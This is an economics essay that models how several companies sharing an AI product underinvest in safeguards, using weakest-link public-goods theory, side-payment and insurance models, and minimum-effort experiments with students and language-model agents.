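*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI supply chain in which the owners' safety efforts add up. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, and the provider and firms all pay for safety training data. Each firm benefits from its own data and the provider's, but the provider's data help less because they are less relevant to the firm's task. Only the firms bear the losses from accidents, so the provider gains from safety only through the access fees it negotiates. Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little because these fees return only part of the value of its effort. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more than would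 maximise the industry's profit. The model covers everyday errors that more data can reduce, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice. In a weakest-link stack, a firm could not make up for the provider's shortfall by collecting more data of its own.

### Paying the weakest owner

If the level rises from 0.69 to 1.32, A gains 1.70 and B gains 1.08, but C loses 0.81 and so would refuse. Caparrós and Finus show that, without payments, any agreement that raises the level leaves the weakest party worse off than if it had stayed out.

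Payments can make every owner better off. Suppose A pays C 0.80 and B pays C 0.40, on condition that C raises its effort to 1.32. Net of the payments, A is 0.90 better off than before, B 0.68 and C 0.39. Paying is in A's and B's own interest, because C's safeguard is the weakest and limits the safety of the whole system.

A and B still have to agree on who pays, and each would prefer that the other did. Caparrós and Finus call an agreement stable if no member would do better by leaving while the rest carry on without it, and no outsider would do better by joining. The three-way agreement is not stable. If A left, B and C together would choose an effort of 1.05, and A would be 1.14 better off than in the original equilibrium without paying anybody. If B left, A and C would choose 1.20, and B would be 0.98 better off. To keep both in the agreement, their combined gain would have to be at least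 2.12, but the agreement produces a total gain of only 1.97.

An agreement between A and C alone is stable and raises safety to 0.70, close to the optimal 0.73. B gains more from it than A does. According to Caparrós and Finus, when the parties differ and can pay each other, there is always at least one stable agreement that raises the level. The three-way agreement could also survive if A and B both believed that it would collapse when either of them left.

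The payment must depend on C's effort. If C receives 1.20 unconditionally, it compares the same benefit with the same cost as before, stays at 0.69 and keeps the money. A and B must therefore be able to verify that C makes an effort of 1.32. An invoice from a consultant shows that C spent money, but not how carefully the consultant looked. Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999), in *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, reach a similar view of rich countries that pay poorer ones to control infectious disease. A donor gets more for its money by tying it to disease control, but needs a working system of contracts, with sanctions for a recipient that doesn't comply. If the product cannot run without C's tool, A and B may be reluctant to cut C off, because the sanction would hurt them too.

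A payment by results can also fail because it costs A and B more than they gain. To get C to choose 1.32 units voluntarily, they would have to cut C's cost from 5 to 2.67 per unit. Subsidising every unit would cost them 3.08, more than their combined gain of 2.78. Subsidising only the units above the 0.69 that C would have supplied anyway would cost 1.47, but they would need to know that baseline.

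*Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games* (Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis, 2025) studies groups whose members bargain over the joint surplus instead of splitting it equally. In the experiments, groups coordinated better when they bargained. Bargaining can discipline low contributors, but it can also discourage effort by making everyone's return less certain.

### Money or help in kind

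Unconditional money does work in some models. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) models two countries that each want to spend a fixed share of their wealth on a public good, so a poor country that receives money spends some of it on the good. With the values used in the paper's experiment, the rich country gains by giving whenever the poor one starts with less than 40% of their joint wealth. Which model fits a safeguard owner depends on why its effort is low. A start-up that wants to hire a security engineer but can't afford one may well spend a grant that way, while a profitable company that has decided the engineer isn't worth the salary probably won't.

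A could instead send its own engineers to work on C's safeguard. Suppose this also costs A 1 per unit. C wants 0.69 units of effort on its safeguard and doesn't mind who supplies them, so the first 0.69 units of help replace C's own work. Caparrós and Finus note that help in kind basically turns a minimum into a sum. A therefore has to supply all the effort on C's safeguard, and nobody has to verify C's effort because C no longer makes any. A now pays 2 per unit, 1 for each safeguard, and chooses ln(10/2) = 1.61, which B is just willing to match. The chance of a safe outcome rises to 0.80. A keeps 4.78 instead of 4.31, B also keeps 4.78, and C keeps 8.

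This produces more safety than the payment does because A's work costs much less than C's. It stops being worthwhile for A if work on C's safeguard costs A more than about 1.3 per unit, which could easily happen with engineers who have never seen C's payment system. C would also have to give those engineers access.

*Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) compares giving money with giving help in kind in a model of two countries. According to Lei and colleagues' summary, money may leave both countries better off than help in kind when the two countries are equally efficient at producing the public good. Caparrós and Finus point out in their review of this work that the case for money is stronger when the recipient can do the work more cheaply than the donor. C has the highest costs of the three owners, so the case for help in kind is stronger in the example.

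Lei and colleagues tested both forms on 140 students in New Zealand, who played in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. One member of each pair was richer and could give to the other before both contributed, and the smaller total decided the level of the public good. The theory predicted a level of 3 in every condition. The averages for the last 20 rounds were all lower:

| Starting wealth of the pair | Gifts of money | Gifts in kind |
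|---|---|---|
| 6.25 and 3.75 | 2.42 | 2.20 |
| 8.25 and 1.75 | 2.46 | 2.77 |

When the players were fairly equal, giving money worked better than giving help in kind, mainly because players wasted less effort on contributions that the other player didn't match. Help in kind worked better when the players were very unequal, mainly because poor players who received money kept too much of it for themselves. In sessions that allowed both, rich players preferred to give in kind even where money would have served them better. There were only 10 to 18 pairs in each condition, so the exact figures mean little. But anyone who pays a much weaker supplier without checking its work should expect the same tendency to keep the money.

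### Hidden costs, unequal stakes and several tasks

The calculations so far assume that every owner knows the others' costs. Barbieri and Malueg (2011) drop that assumption in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*. An owner that knows only its own cost can't be sure that its extra effort will count, because another owner may do less. It therefore multiplies the benefit by the probability that all the others do at least as much. If B puts that probability at 60%, it raises its effort until 0.6 × 10 × e^(−x) equals its cost of 2, which happens at 1.10 instead of 1.61.

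The exception is an owner whose cost is the highest that anyone considers possible. In the best equilibrium, it can count on the others to do at least as much as it does, so it makes the most effort it is willing to make. If everyone knows that costs never exceed 5, C still puts in 0.69 and safety stays at 0.50. Secrecy lowers safety in stacks where the weakest owner's cost is lower than the others feared.

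Barbieri and Malueg find that if owners can announce their exact costs beforehand, honest announcements are an equilibrium and lead to the same result as known costs. If owners can only say whether their costs tend to be high or low, they won't be sincere. The model has no enforceable payments between owners, though. Once A and B offer to compensate C, C has a reason to exaggerate its costs. It is unclear how much secrecy matters. *Identifying Tipping Points in a Decision-Theoretic Model of Network Security* (2012) reports that Grossklags and Johnson found complete information improved payoffs by no more than 18% in a weakest-link security game where players could also buy insurance.

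Willing effort depends on the ratio v/c, so an owner with low costs can still be the weakest if it has little at stake. If a safe outcome were worth only 1.5 to A, its willing effort would be ln 1.5 = 0.41, less than C's, and safety would fall to 0.33. At a stake of 1 or less, A would do nothing. Tsoy's provider, which bears no direct cost from accidents, would also do nothing if its fees didn't depend on safety. A buyer who looks for a stack's weak point among small, poorly funded suppliers may therefore overlook a large one with little to lose.

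Fixed costs also matter. C's net gain in the best equilibrium is 1.53, so if its consultant charged a fixed fee of 2 on top of the cost per unit, C would do nothing. The other two owners would then have no reason to do anything either.

An owner may also have to divide its effort among several tasks. Suppose C's safeguard has to cover two routes, such as stolen accounts and injected commands, and each needs separate work at 5 per unit. Raising both by one unit costs C 10, as much as a safe outcome is worth to it, so the effort it is willing to make drops to zero. Conditional payments are also harder to use when there are several tasks. If A and B pay C for every test it runs, C can earn the money by running many tests on the route that is easier to test, while an attacker uses the other one.

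Finally, an owner may be able to protect itself without the others. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, raises this objection to the example of the low-lying island. If two people share a square island, each would normally wall the sea-facing edges of their own half, a length equal to two sides of the square. Either could add a wall across the middle, bringing their total to three sides, and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. By analogy, suppose A could protect its own stake for 1.5 per unit instead of 1. It would choose an effort of 1.90 and keep 5.65, compared with the 4.31 it gets by matching C.

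When one owner of an AI product protects itself, the other owners may not benefit the way the neighbour on the island benefits from A's wall. A cloud host that isolates each customer's servers prevents a break-in at the appliance shop from spreading to its other customers, but does not help shoppers whose refunds a thief has already taken. If A protects only itself and neglects its part of the common defence, the chance of a safe outcome for B and C can fall to zero.

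## What changes as owners are added

Suppose the appliance shop connects another tool to its assistant, such as a courier's service that arranges returns. One more company might now neglect its safeguard. Whether this makes the product less safe depends on how hard it is for the new company to maintain its safeguard, whether harm can spread from one owner to another, and how confident the owners are in each other.

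### Equal and unequal costs

Varian found that when the owners in a weakest-link system are identical, their best equilibrium is also the social optimum, however many owners there are. If every owner is like B, the chance of a safe outcome is 0.80 whether there are two owners or twenty. Each added owner raises the group's gain from a safe outcome by 10 and its cost per unit of effort by 2, so the best level of effort stays the same.

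When efforts add up, adding identical owners widens the gap between the effort they make and the optimum. Twenty owners like B would still put in only 1.61 units of effort in total. But all twenty benefit from every unit, so the optimum would be 4.61 units, which would give a 0.99 chance of a safe outcome.

When costs differ, the weakest-link equilibrium and the optimum move apart. With the stakes and the curve of the running example, the chances of a safe outcome are

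best equilibrium: 1 − (highest cost) / 10

social optimum: 1 − (average cost) / 10

A and B alone would reach a safety level of 0.80, against an optimum of 0.85. When C joins, safety falls to 0.50, against an optimum of 0.73, and when D joins it falls to 0.20, against an optimum of 0.60. Part of this decline would happen even if the owners cooperated perfectly, because C's and D's safeguards are expensive to run well. If D's cost were 2 instead of 8, the best equilibrium would stay at 0.50 when D joined, and the optimum would rise slightly, to 0.75.

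After allowing for what they save on effort, A, B and C lose a total of 5.24 when D joins, and D gains only 0.21. They might still want D's tool if it brings in enough extra business to outweigh this loss.

What happens if a company keeps adding suppliers without knowing their costs? Suppose each owner's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10. For any t between 0 and 1, a single cost is below 10t with probability t, and all n costs are below 10t with probability tⁿ. As a share of 10, the highest cost is therefore on average

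∫₀¹ (1 − tⁿ) dt = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

Expected safety in the best equilibrium is 1/(n + 1). The average cost has an expected value of 5 for any n, so expected safety at the optimum is 0.50. When efforts add up, the owner with the lowest cost makes the effort. The lowest cost is on average 10/(n + 1), which gives an expected safety of n/(n + 1).

| Number of owners | Weakest link, best equilibrium | Weakest link, optimum | Total effort, equilibrium |
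|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Varian's general result is that adding owners makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on the sum of their efforts, and less reliable if it depends on the lowest effort among them.

How fast safety falls depends on the range of costs. If no cost could exceed 5, expected safety with nine owners would be 0.55, and it would never drop below 0.50 however many joined. A builder that rejects suppliers with very high costs could therefore add many others without reducing safety much.

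### Harm that spreads from one owner to another

In a pure weakest-link system, an owner gains nothing by doing more than the least careful owner. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) study a case in which an owner's protection always does some good, but less when others have none. Their main example is an airline that can screen the bags its own passengers check in but not those transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a bag that luggage checks in Malta had missed and that was later transferred to the flight.

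Kunreuther and Heal also apply the model to computer networks, which are closer to an AI product. Each of n owners either buys full protection at price c or buys none. An unprotected owner has a probability p of letting harm in directly and a probability q of passing harm on to any given other owner, even a protected one. An owner that suffers harm loses L, and a second breach adds nothing to the loss.

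If the other n − 1 owners have no protection, an owner escapes harm from all of them with probability (1 − q)^(n−1). Its own protection only makes a difference in that case, since otherwise it loses L anyway. It therefore buys protection only if

c < pL(1 − q)^(n−1)

The table uses p = 0.1, L = 1,000 and q = 0.05.

| Number of owners | Chance that no harm arrives from the others | Highest price worth paying if no one else has protection | Expected loss per owner if nobody has protection |
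|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.815 | 81.5 | 267 |
| 20 | 0.377 | 37.7 | 660 |

At a price of 60, an owner would buy protection if it were alone or one of five, but not if it were one of 20 and nobody else had any. With 20 owners there are therefore two equilibria. In one, everybody buys, because protection saves an owner 100 when all the others have it. In the other, nobody buys, and each owner can expect to lose 660, although each could have been safe for 60 if all had bought.

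The group can also move from the bad equilibrium to the good one. With m unprotected neighbours, protection is worth 100 × 0.95^m, which is 59.9 for ten neighbours and 63.0 for nine. If ten of the 20 owners buy protection, each of the other ten has only nine unprotected neighbours and gains by buying it. If only nine buy, each of the others has ten unprotected neighbours and would lose by buying. The first ten must also keep their protection until others join them, even though each would save a little by dropping out before then.

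Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, extend the model to unequal owners, where one owner buying protection may be enough to lead the rest to buy it. In one example, two owners each have a 0.1 chance of letting harm in and a 0.1 chance of passing it on, while a third passes it on with probability 0.5. The loss is again 1,000. If nobody has protection, it is worth 100 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 to each of the first two, so neither will pay 85 for it. Even if one of them bought it, it would be worth only 50 to the other. Once the third owner buys it, perhaps because a regulator insists, it is worth 90 to each of the first two, and both buy it. If one of them faced a price of 95, it would wait until the other had bought protection and the value had risen to 100. Heal and Kunreuther call such a chain of purchases a cascade.

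A minimal critical coalition is the smallest group of owners that can tip everyone else. If each owner is as likely to pass harm to one owner as to another, the coalition consists of the owners most likely to pass harm on. For an AI product, that might be a tool operator whose service exchanges data with every other component. In a weakest-link system, the owner to help is the one with the highest cost, who may be a different owner.

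The number of owners matters much less if each harm can strike only once. A bomb destroys one plane, so adding airlines creates more places where a bomb could start but lowers the chance that it reaches any particular airline. In this version of the model, the highest price worth paying levels off at pL × e^(−q), or 95.1 with the same numbers. A malicious instruction that copies itself from tool to tool would behave like the computer virus, while a fraudulent refund that only one shop can pay out is more like the bomb.

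The model also assumes that an owner can't protect itself against harm from the others. Kunreuther and Heal mention one exception, the airline El Al, which screens transferred bags. If protection stopped harm from every source, it would be worth the whole expected loss in the last column of the table, and an owner with 19 unprotected neighbours would pay up to 660 for it. A builder that inspects everything its connected tools return may therefore have more reason to put effort into safety as the number of careless suppliers grows.

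*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses Kunreuther and Heal's mechanism in a theorem about AI agents in finance. When one firm's weak protection raises its neighbours' risk, firms that decide separately invest too little in protection.

### Doubts about the other owners

Identical owners can still do badly in a weakest-link system if they doubt one another. Suppose that a safe outcome is worth twice the cost of the effort, and that an owner thinks each of the others will make the effort with probability 0.95, independently of the rest. Its own effort pays if

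2 × 0.95^(n−1) > 1

With 14 owners the left side is 1.03, so the effort is just worthwhile. With 15 it is 0.98, and the owner is better off doing nothing. The limit depends heavily on confidence. It would be 69 owners at a probability of 0.99, but only seven at 0.90. It also assumes that owners neglect their safeguards independently. If there were instead a 0.05 chance that all the others would neglect theirs together, for instance because they all follow the same bad industry advice, the effort would be worthwhile with any number of owners.

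Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, address where a probability such as 0.95 would come from by comparing how much players lose from different mistakes. In their game, each player's payoff is the lowest effort in the group minus c times their own effort, where c is less than 1. Any effort level is an equilibrium if all players choose it, regardless of c or the number of players.

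With two players, one who is a unit too high wastes c. One who is a unit too low brings down the minimum and loses 1 − c. If c is more than 1/2, it costs more to aim too high, and low effort is the safer choice. There is no agreed way to extend this comparison to larger groups, but Goeree and Holt use a formula called a potential, which changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its effort. For this game it is

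V = (lowest effort) − c × (sum of all efforts)

If all n players choose the same effort e, V equals e(1 − nc). V is greatest at the highest possible effort if c is below 1/n, and at the lowest if c is above 1/n. For the highest effort to maximize V, the benefit of effort must therefore be more than three times its cost in a group of three, and more than six times its cost for the six owners in the refund example. This condition is far stricter than the one calculated with a fixed 0.95, which allowed 14 owners when the benefit was twice the cost.

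The case for using the potential comes from a logit model, in which players choose options with higher payoffs more often but not always, and a parameter sets the size of their errors. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, show that this model gives a unique pattern of behaviour, in which effort is lower when effort costs more or there are more players. An extra unit of effort helps only if everyone else's effort is already at least that high, and in a larger group it is more likely that someone has mistakenly chosen less. As the errors shrink, the pattern approaches the equilibrium with the highest potential.

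The same method works for the owners in the running example because they all have the same stake. The potential is one owner's benefit, 10 × P(x), minus the total cost of all the owners' effort. If every owner makes the same effort x, the potential is highest when 10 × e^(−x) equals the sum of their costs per unit of effort. If that sum exceeds 10, the potential is highest at zero effort.

| Owners | Social optimum | Best equilibrium | Equilibrium with the highest potential |
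|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| A, B and C | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| A, B, C and D | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Two owners like B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Four owners like B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Varian's finding that adding identical owners does no harm holds only if the owners reach the best equilibrium. Under the potential criterion, five owners like B would make no effort.

That is probably too pessimistic for companies that can talk to each other, sign contracts and watch what happens over time, none of which the logit model includes. It fits better where owners barely know of one another, as when an agent picks its tools while it works. The kind of uncertainty also matters. Asheim and a colleague (2007) examined minimum-effort games in which players have incomplete information, and concluded that a small amount of incomplete information could not by itself explain which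 equilibrium people reach in experiments.

### Insurance instead of protection

An owner that doubts the others may prefer to reduce its own losses. In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) let each player choose between protection, such as a firewall, and self-insurance, such as a backup. Protection lowers the chance of a successful attack on everybody, and in the weakest-link version that chance depends on the lowest level of protection in the group. Self-insurance reduces only the player's own loss, but it works whatever the others do.

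Players can choose any level of either from 0 to 1. If protection is cheaper than insurance, and both cost less than the expected loss, players prefer to protect only when the common level of protection is above

(expected loss − cost of full insurance) / (expected loss − cost of full protection)

Suppose an owner expects to lose 100 without any safeguards, and that full protection costs 30 and full insurance costs 50. If the shared level of protection is below 50/70, or about 0.71, each owner would rather buy insurance than contribute to a defence that often fails.

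Grossklags and colleagues point out that protection becomes fragile as the group grows. If each owner has even a small chance of dropping out, at least one almost certainly will in a large enough group, and the others turn to insurance. With the costs above and a 0.05 chance that any other owner drops out, full protection has an expected cost of 48.5 for an owner in a group of five, slightly less than the price of insurance. In a group of six it is 52.6, so the owner insures instead. If insurance were not available, protection would be worthwhile in groups of up to 24 owners.

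Insurance may leave the owners better off, since it limits what they lose when coordination fails, but it may not help their customers. A shop that keeps a copy of its order database can reopen quickly after an attack, but the copy does nothing for people whose addresses the attackers have published. Insurance can therefore make a larger stack more dangerous for everyone else even as it reduces the danger to the owners.

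### Attackers who pick the easiest owner

Some attackers want a single victim rather than the whole product. A gang looking for any company's passwords might break into the least protected company and leave the others alone. Grossklags and colleagues call this a weakest-target game. For almost all the values they consider, the players make more effort than would be best for the group, because each tries to stay slightly ahead of the least protected one. Insurance becomes less common as players are added, since the attacker is less likely to choose any one of them.

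*Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) studies an attacker who sees how well each target is protected before choosing one. If the targets are independent, the defenders tend to protect too much. For example, suppose ten owners would each lose 10 in a successful attack and can protect themselves fully for 2. In equilibrium all ten do so, because anyone who did less would become the target. Together they spend 20 to stop one attack that would have cost 10. Two owners doing the same would spend only 4. In this simple model, the waste keeps growing with the number of defenders, but in a more general one, where targets can lose value even if nobody attacks them, it stays within a fixed limit relative to the best outcome.

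Lou and colleagues then let harm spread between targets and approximate the equilibria by computer. They divide a network of 64 targets among different numbers of defenders, from one for the whole network to one for each target. When harm spreads only weakly, the combined result with a few defenders is about the same as with one, but it is much worse with many, mainly because they over-protect.

When harm spreads easily, a moderate number of defenders produces the worst results, with far too little protection, while a very large number comes close to the optimum. A defender with several targets gains less by driving an attacker away from one, because the attacker may move to another of the defender's targets or reach the first through a neighbour. A defender with just one target only tries to make it less attractive than the others. This competition raises everyone's protection, which happens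 to offset the usual tendency to underprotect when harm spreads.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In sections of real power networks, Lou and colleagues found mostly over-protection, even when harm spread fairly easily, and most ways of dividing the network were close to optimal. Their experiment also keeps the number of targets fixed, so it is a better guide to splitting one company's systems among several owners than to adding a supplier like D, which brings a new safeguard.

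### More routes, or more checks on one route

A new supplier often brings a new route as well as a new owner, and extra routes are a burden even if one company owns them all. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, a survey by Paarporn and Marden (2026), covers Colonel Blotto games, in which two sides divide limited resources among several contests. In the weakest-link version, a defender with budget X has to hold all n openings, and an attacker with budget Y needs only one. Whoever puts more into an opening wins it, and each side has to keep to its budget only on average. The defender's chance of holding everything is

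1 − nY/(2X) if X is at least nY

X/(2nY) if X is less than nY

The attacker puts everything into one opening chosen at random, while the defender draws a random amount and puts that amount into every opening. A defender with ten times the attacker's budget succeeds with probability 0.95 if there is one opening, 0.75 if there are five, 0.50 if there are ten and 0.25 if there are 20. To keep the probability at 0.95, the defender's spending must grow in proportion to the number of openings, so five openings would require 50 times the attacker's budget.

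This helps to explain why adding identical owners does no harm in Varian's model. Each new owner has its own stake and pays for its own safeguard, so total spending grows with the number of routes. If A alone had to cover several routes at 1 per unit each, with its stake still at 10, safety would fall from 0.90 with one route to 0.60 with four. But A is a much better owner for an extra route than D. If A ran D's safeguard at that price, safety in the best equilibrium would rise from 0.20 back to 0.50, and A would keep 3.61 instead of 1.78.

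New owners can also add checks to an existing route. Cheng models a team whose members independently look for the same error and all suffer if everyone misses it. If they share the work equally, each member is more likely to miss the error as the team grows, because the others will probably catch it. The team as a whole may do better or worse, and does better only if a 1% rise in a member's miss rate reduces the burden of further care by more than 1%.

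With the cost curve of the running example, the reduction is exactly 1%, so adding owners doesn't change the share of errors that get past all of them. That share is 20% with one owner like B, with two owners who each miss 45%, and with four who each miss 67%.

Redundancy does harm if the cost of care falls more slowly than that. Suppose an owner with a stake of 10 pays 4 × (1 − √m) to miss a share m of errors, so that perfect checking costs 4. An owner working alone misses 4% of errors. Two owners who share the work equally each miss 34%, and 12% get past both. If one of them agreed to do no checking, the other would go back to missing only 4%.

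## Experiments with people and with AI agents

A weakest-link system can settle at any common level of effort up to the most its weakest owner is willing to make, so we can't predict from theory alone how much effort a group will make. Economists have therefore run laboratory experiments in which people play the owners for money. Some safeguards are now AI agents that decide how much to check, and researchers have run similar experiments with language models.

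### The minimum-effort game

In the minimum-effort game, each member of a group privately chooses a whole number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort. The players then learn the lowest number that anyone chose. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, paid each player, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)

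The table shows some of the possible earnings.

| Own number | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

Everyone does best if all choose 7, but a player who chooses 7 risks ending up with 0.10, while a player who chooses 1 is sure of 0.70. Costs are the same for everyone, so no player is like owner C, who would refuse a high level of effort even if the others guaranteed theirs. If a group fails to reach 7, it is probably because its members doubt each other.

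Van Huyck and colleagues had groups of 14 to 16 people play ten rounds without talking. From the fourth round on, the lowest number was 1 in all seven groups. Pairs did far better when the same two people played together repeatedly, with 12 of 14 pairs reaching 7. They did not manage this when partners changed at random each round.

In four sessions, the experimenters removed the cost of effort after the first ten rounds, and the players quickly moved to 7. When the experimenters restored the cost for five final rounds, the groups' effort collapsed again. This suggests that a temporary subsidy for safeguards may not leave good habits behind.

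*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collects results from several such experiments. The table shows the groups' results in the fifth round.

| People in the group | Number of groups | Lowest number was 7 | Lowest number was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

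Part of the reason is that doubts about each of the other members add up, as they did for owners whose benefit was twice their cost. If everyone chooses either 1 or 7, a member of a pair should choose 7 when the partner is more likely than not to do so. In a group of 15, a member should choose 7 only when each of the other 14 has a probability above about 0.95 of choosing it.

At these payoffs, the potential criterion that Goeree and Holt use favours the lowest effort in every group of three or more, and favours no particular effort level for pairs. Its prediction holds for the larger groups, but pairs and some groups of three make more effort than it suggests.

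Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes the continued fall in the lowest number once play has begun to strategic uncertainty. Weber builds on a later model of Crawford's, in which players start from similar beliefs whatever the size of the group. In each later round they move part of the way from their own last choice towards the group's lowest, with some random variation. Suppose everyone is at 5, and in the next round one player tries 6 and another slips to 4. The 6 doesn't raise the group's lowest number, but the 4 lowers it, which costs everybody money, and the others start to move down towards 4. Somebody is more likely to slip in a larger group.

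### Growing a large group from a small one

Weber wondered why large firms manage to coordinate when large groups in the laboratory almost never do. One possible answer is that most firms start small. He tested this with groups of 12 students and slightly lower payments. Everyone earned 0.90 if all chose 7, and a player who chose 7 lost 0.30 if someone else chose 1.

Five groups played with all 12 members from the start. In another 12 sessions, two people played for several rounds, and then others joined, almost always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. In nine of these sessions, newcomers saw the lowest number from each earlier round, and the existing players knew this. In the other three, newcomers waited in a separate room and learned nothing about the earlier rounds.

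In all but one session, the original pair stayed at 7 for at least two rounds in a row before anyone else joined. The table shows where the groups stood by their fourth round with 12 members.

| How the group formed | Lowest number in each session | Players who chose 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 members from the start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 3 of 60 |
| Grew, newcomers saw the history | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 | 32 of 108 |
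| Grew, newcomers did not see it | 1, 1, 1 | 0 of 36 |

Three of the nine groups with a shared history stayed at 7 as they grew from two members to 12, although one of them fell to 4 shortly afterwards. Even the groups that eventually fell to 1 stayed above it until they had at least nine members, a size at which groups that start large nearly always fail. Growth didn't help the groups without a shared history, whose lowest number was below 7 by the time they had four members and was 1 by the time they had eight. At least six of the ten newcomers in each session chose less than 7 in their first round.

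The evidence is weaker than the number of students suggests, because members of a group influence each other. When Weber counted each session as a single observation, the advantage of growth with a shared history was only borderline significant.

Adding members was risky even when groups grew successfully. The lowest number fell 34 times in the growth sessions, and 24 of those drops coincided with a new arrival. In one session, the players seemed to conclude that the number always drops by one when somebody joins, and several lowered their choices in advance. In a follow-up experiment, Weber let a participant acting as manager decide how fast each group grew. All four managers went too fast at first, but two started again more slowly and ended with groups of 12 whose lowest numbers were 6 and 7.

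For the appliance shop, this suggests connecting new suppliers one at a time and showing each one how well the existing owners have kept up their safeguards. By contrast, when an assistant picks its tools while it works, each new tool operator joins without knowing what the others have been doing.

### How common is the failure?

Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. The economist Colin Camerer had written in 2003 that it is common. Devetag and Ortmann argue that fairly modest changes to the game often improve the outcome. They don't dispute the original result, which other researchers reproduced with as few as six players.

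One such change is to make effort more rewarding. Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment by Brandts and Cooper in which more groups coordinated successfully when the best outcome paid more. Goeree and Holt found that groups of two and three chose high effort more often when it cost less. Giving people more rounds also helps. Berninghaus and Ehrhart had groups play more rounds for less money each, so that experimenting put less money at risk, and effort rose, though not to the level needed for the best outcome. When Van Huyck and other colleagues offered 101 levels of effort instead of seven and doubled the number of rounds, effort tended to rise gradually. Devetag and Ortmann suspect that both changes contributed.

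Communication can greatly help two people coordinate. In a related game, each player can take a safe 800 points, or try for 1,000 and get nothing unless the partner also tries for it. Pairs often failed to reach 1,000 when they couldn't communicate, and still failed fairly often when only one of them could send a message. When both could, the failures disappeared. Weber cautions that large groups find the minimum-effort game difficult even when they can talk.

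Competition between groups may help somewhat larger groups coordinate. Weber cites work on this by Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel as one of a few studies in which different incentives improved coordination among seven or eight players. For AI products, the nearest equivalent would be two shopping assistants, each with its own suppliers, competing for customers who care about safety.

How strictly the outcome depends on the lowest choice also matters. In another experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues, nine players earned money according to the group's median choice. Those groups reached neither the best outcome nor the safest one and tended to stay near the median of their first round. A stack that isn't strictly a weakest-link system might likewise keep the standard its owners start with. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the median game also had much larger penalties for being far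 from the group.

Camerer's claim and Devetag and Ortmann's are both weak evidence of how often companies fail to coordinate, because the proportion of failures in the literature depends on which conditions researchers chose to test, and many later experiments tested possible remedies. The results are more useful for identifying dangerous conditions, such as a large group, little communication, changing partners and a reward for effort that is small relative to its cost.

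### From students to companies

Like the logit model, the minimum-effort game leaves out the talks and contracts that help companies coordinate. Companies may also deal with each other for years, while Weber's longest sessions lasted 22 rounds. The collapse to 1 is therefore a poor forecast for three firms with a contract and regular meetings.

In other respects, companies have a harder task. The students learned the group's lowest choice after every round, but the builder of a shopping assistant may find out only when a thief gets through that the payment operator has stopped updating its card rule. The students also knew exactly what effort would cost and what everyone would gain from it, which few safeguard owners know.

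Another important difference is that the owners have unequal costs. In the laboratory, a unit of effort that everyone matched was worth twice its cost to every player. For owners A, B and C at a common effort of 0.30, a small increase that all three match is worth about 7.4 times its cost to A, 3.7 times its cost to B and only 1.5 times its cost to C. A and B therefore have more reason than the students to risk a higher level, and C has less. Since the weakest safeguard decides the outcome, C's doubts probably matter most. The experiments also can't show how a group would deal with an owner like C at efforts above 0.69, the most that C is willing to make.

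The effect of higher stakes is harder to judge. A student who wrongly trusts the group loses less than about a dollar in a round, while a company that spends heavily on a safeguard may have to justify the expense to its board. But the company could also lose far more from an attack. If benefits and costs grow in proportion, the best choice stays the same for an owner that cares only about average profit. A small supplier that could go bankrupt might well be more cautious, but caution could lead it either to protect the product or to save its money.

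### AI agents in the same game

If AI agents operate the safeguards, what matters is partly how the agents respond to doubt. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models, with between 0.6 billion and 70 billion weights, on six economic games. In their weakest-link game, ten players in two groups of five chose an effort from 0 to 10, and each earned

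2 × (lowest effort among all ten) − (own effort)

Matched effort is again worth twice its cost. Kumar and colleagues ran the standard version of the five-round game 50 times per model. Average effort was within 20% of the best possible level in 64% of cases. They contrast this with people, whose average effort typically falls to about 3 or 4 within five to ten rounds.

This looks much better than the human record, but an average can be misleading in a weakest-link game. If nine agents choose 10 and one chooses 0, their average effort is 9, within 20% of the maximum, but the lowest effort is 0 and the nine each lose 10 points. The instructions also stated that everyone would do best if all the agents chose 10.

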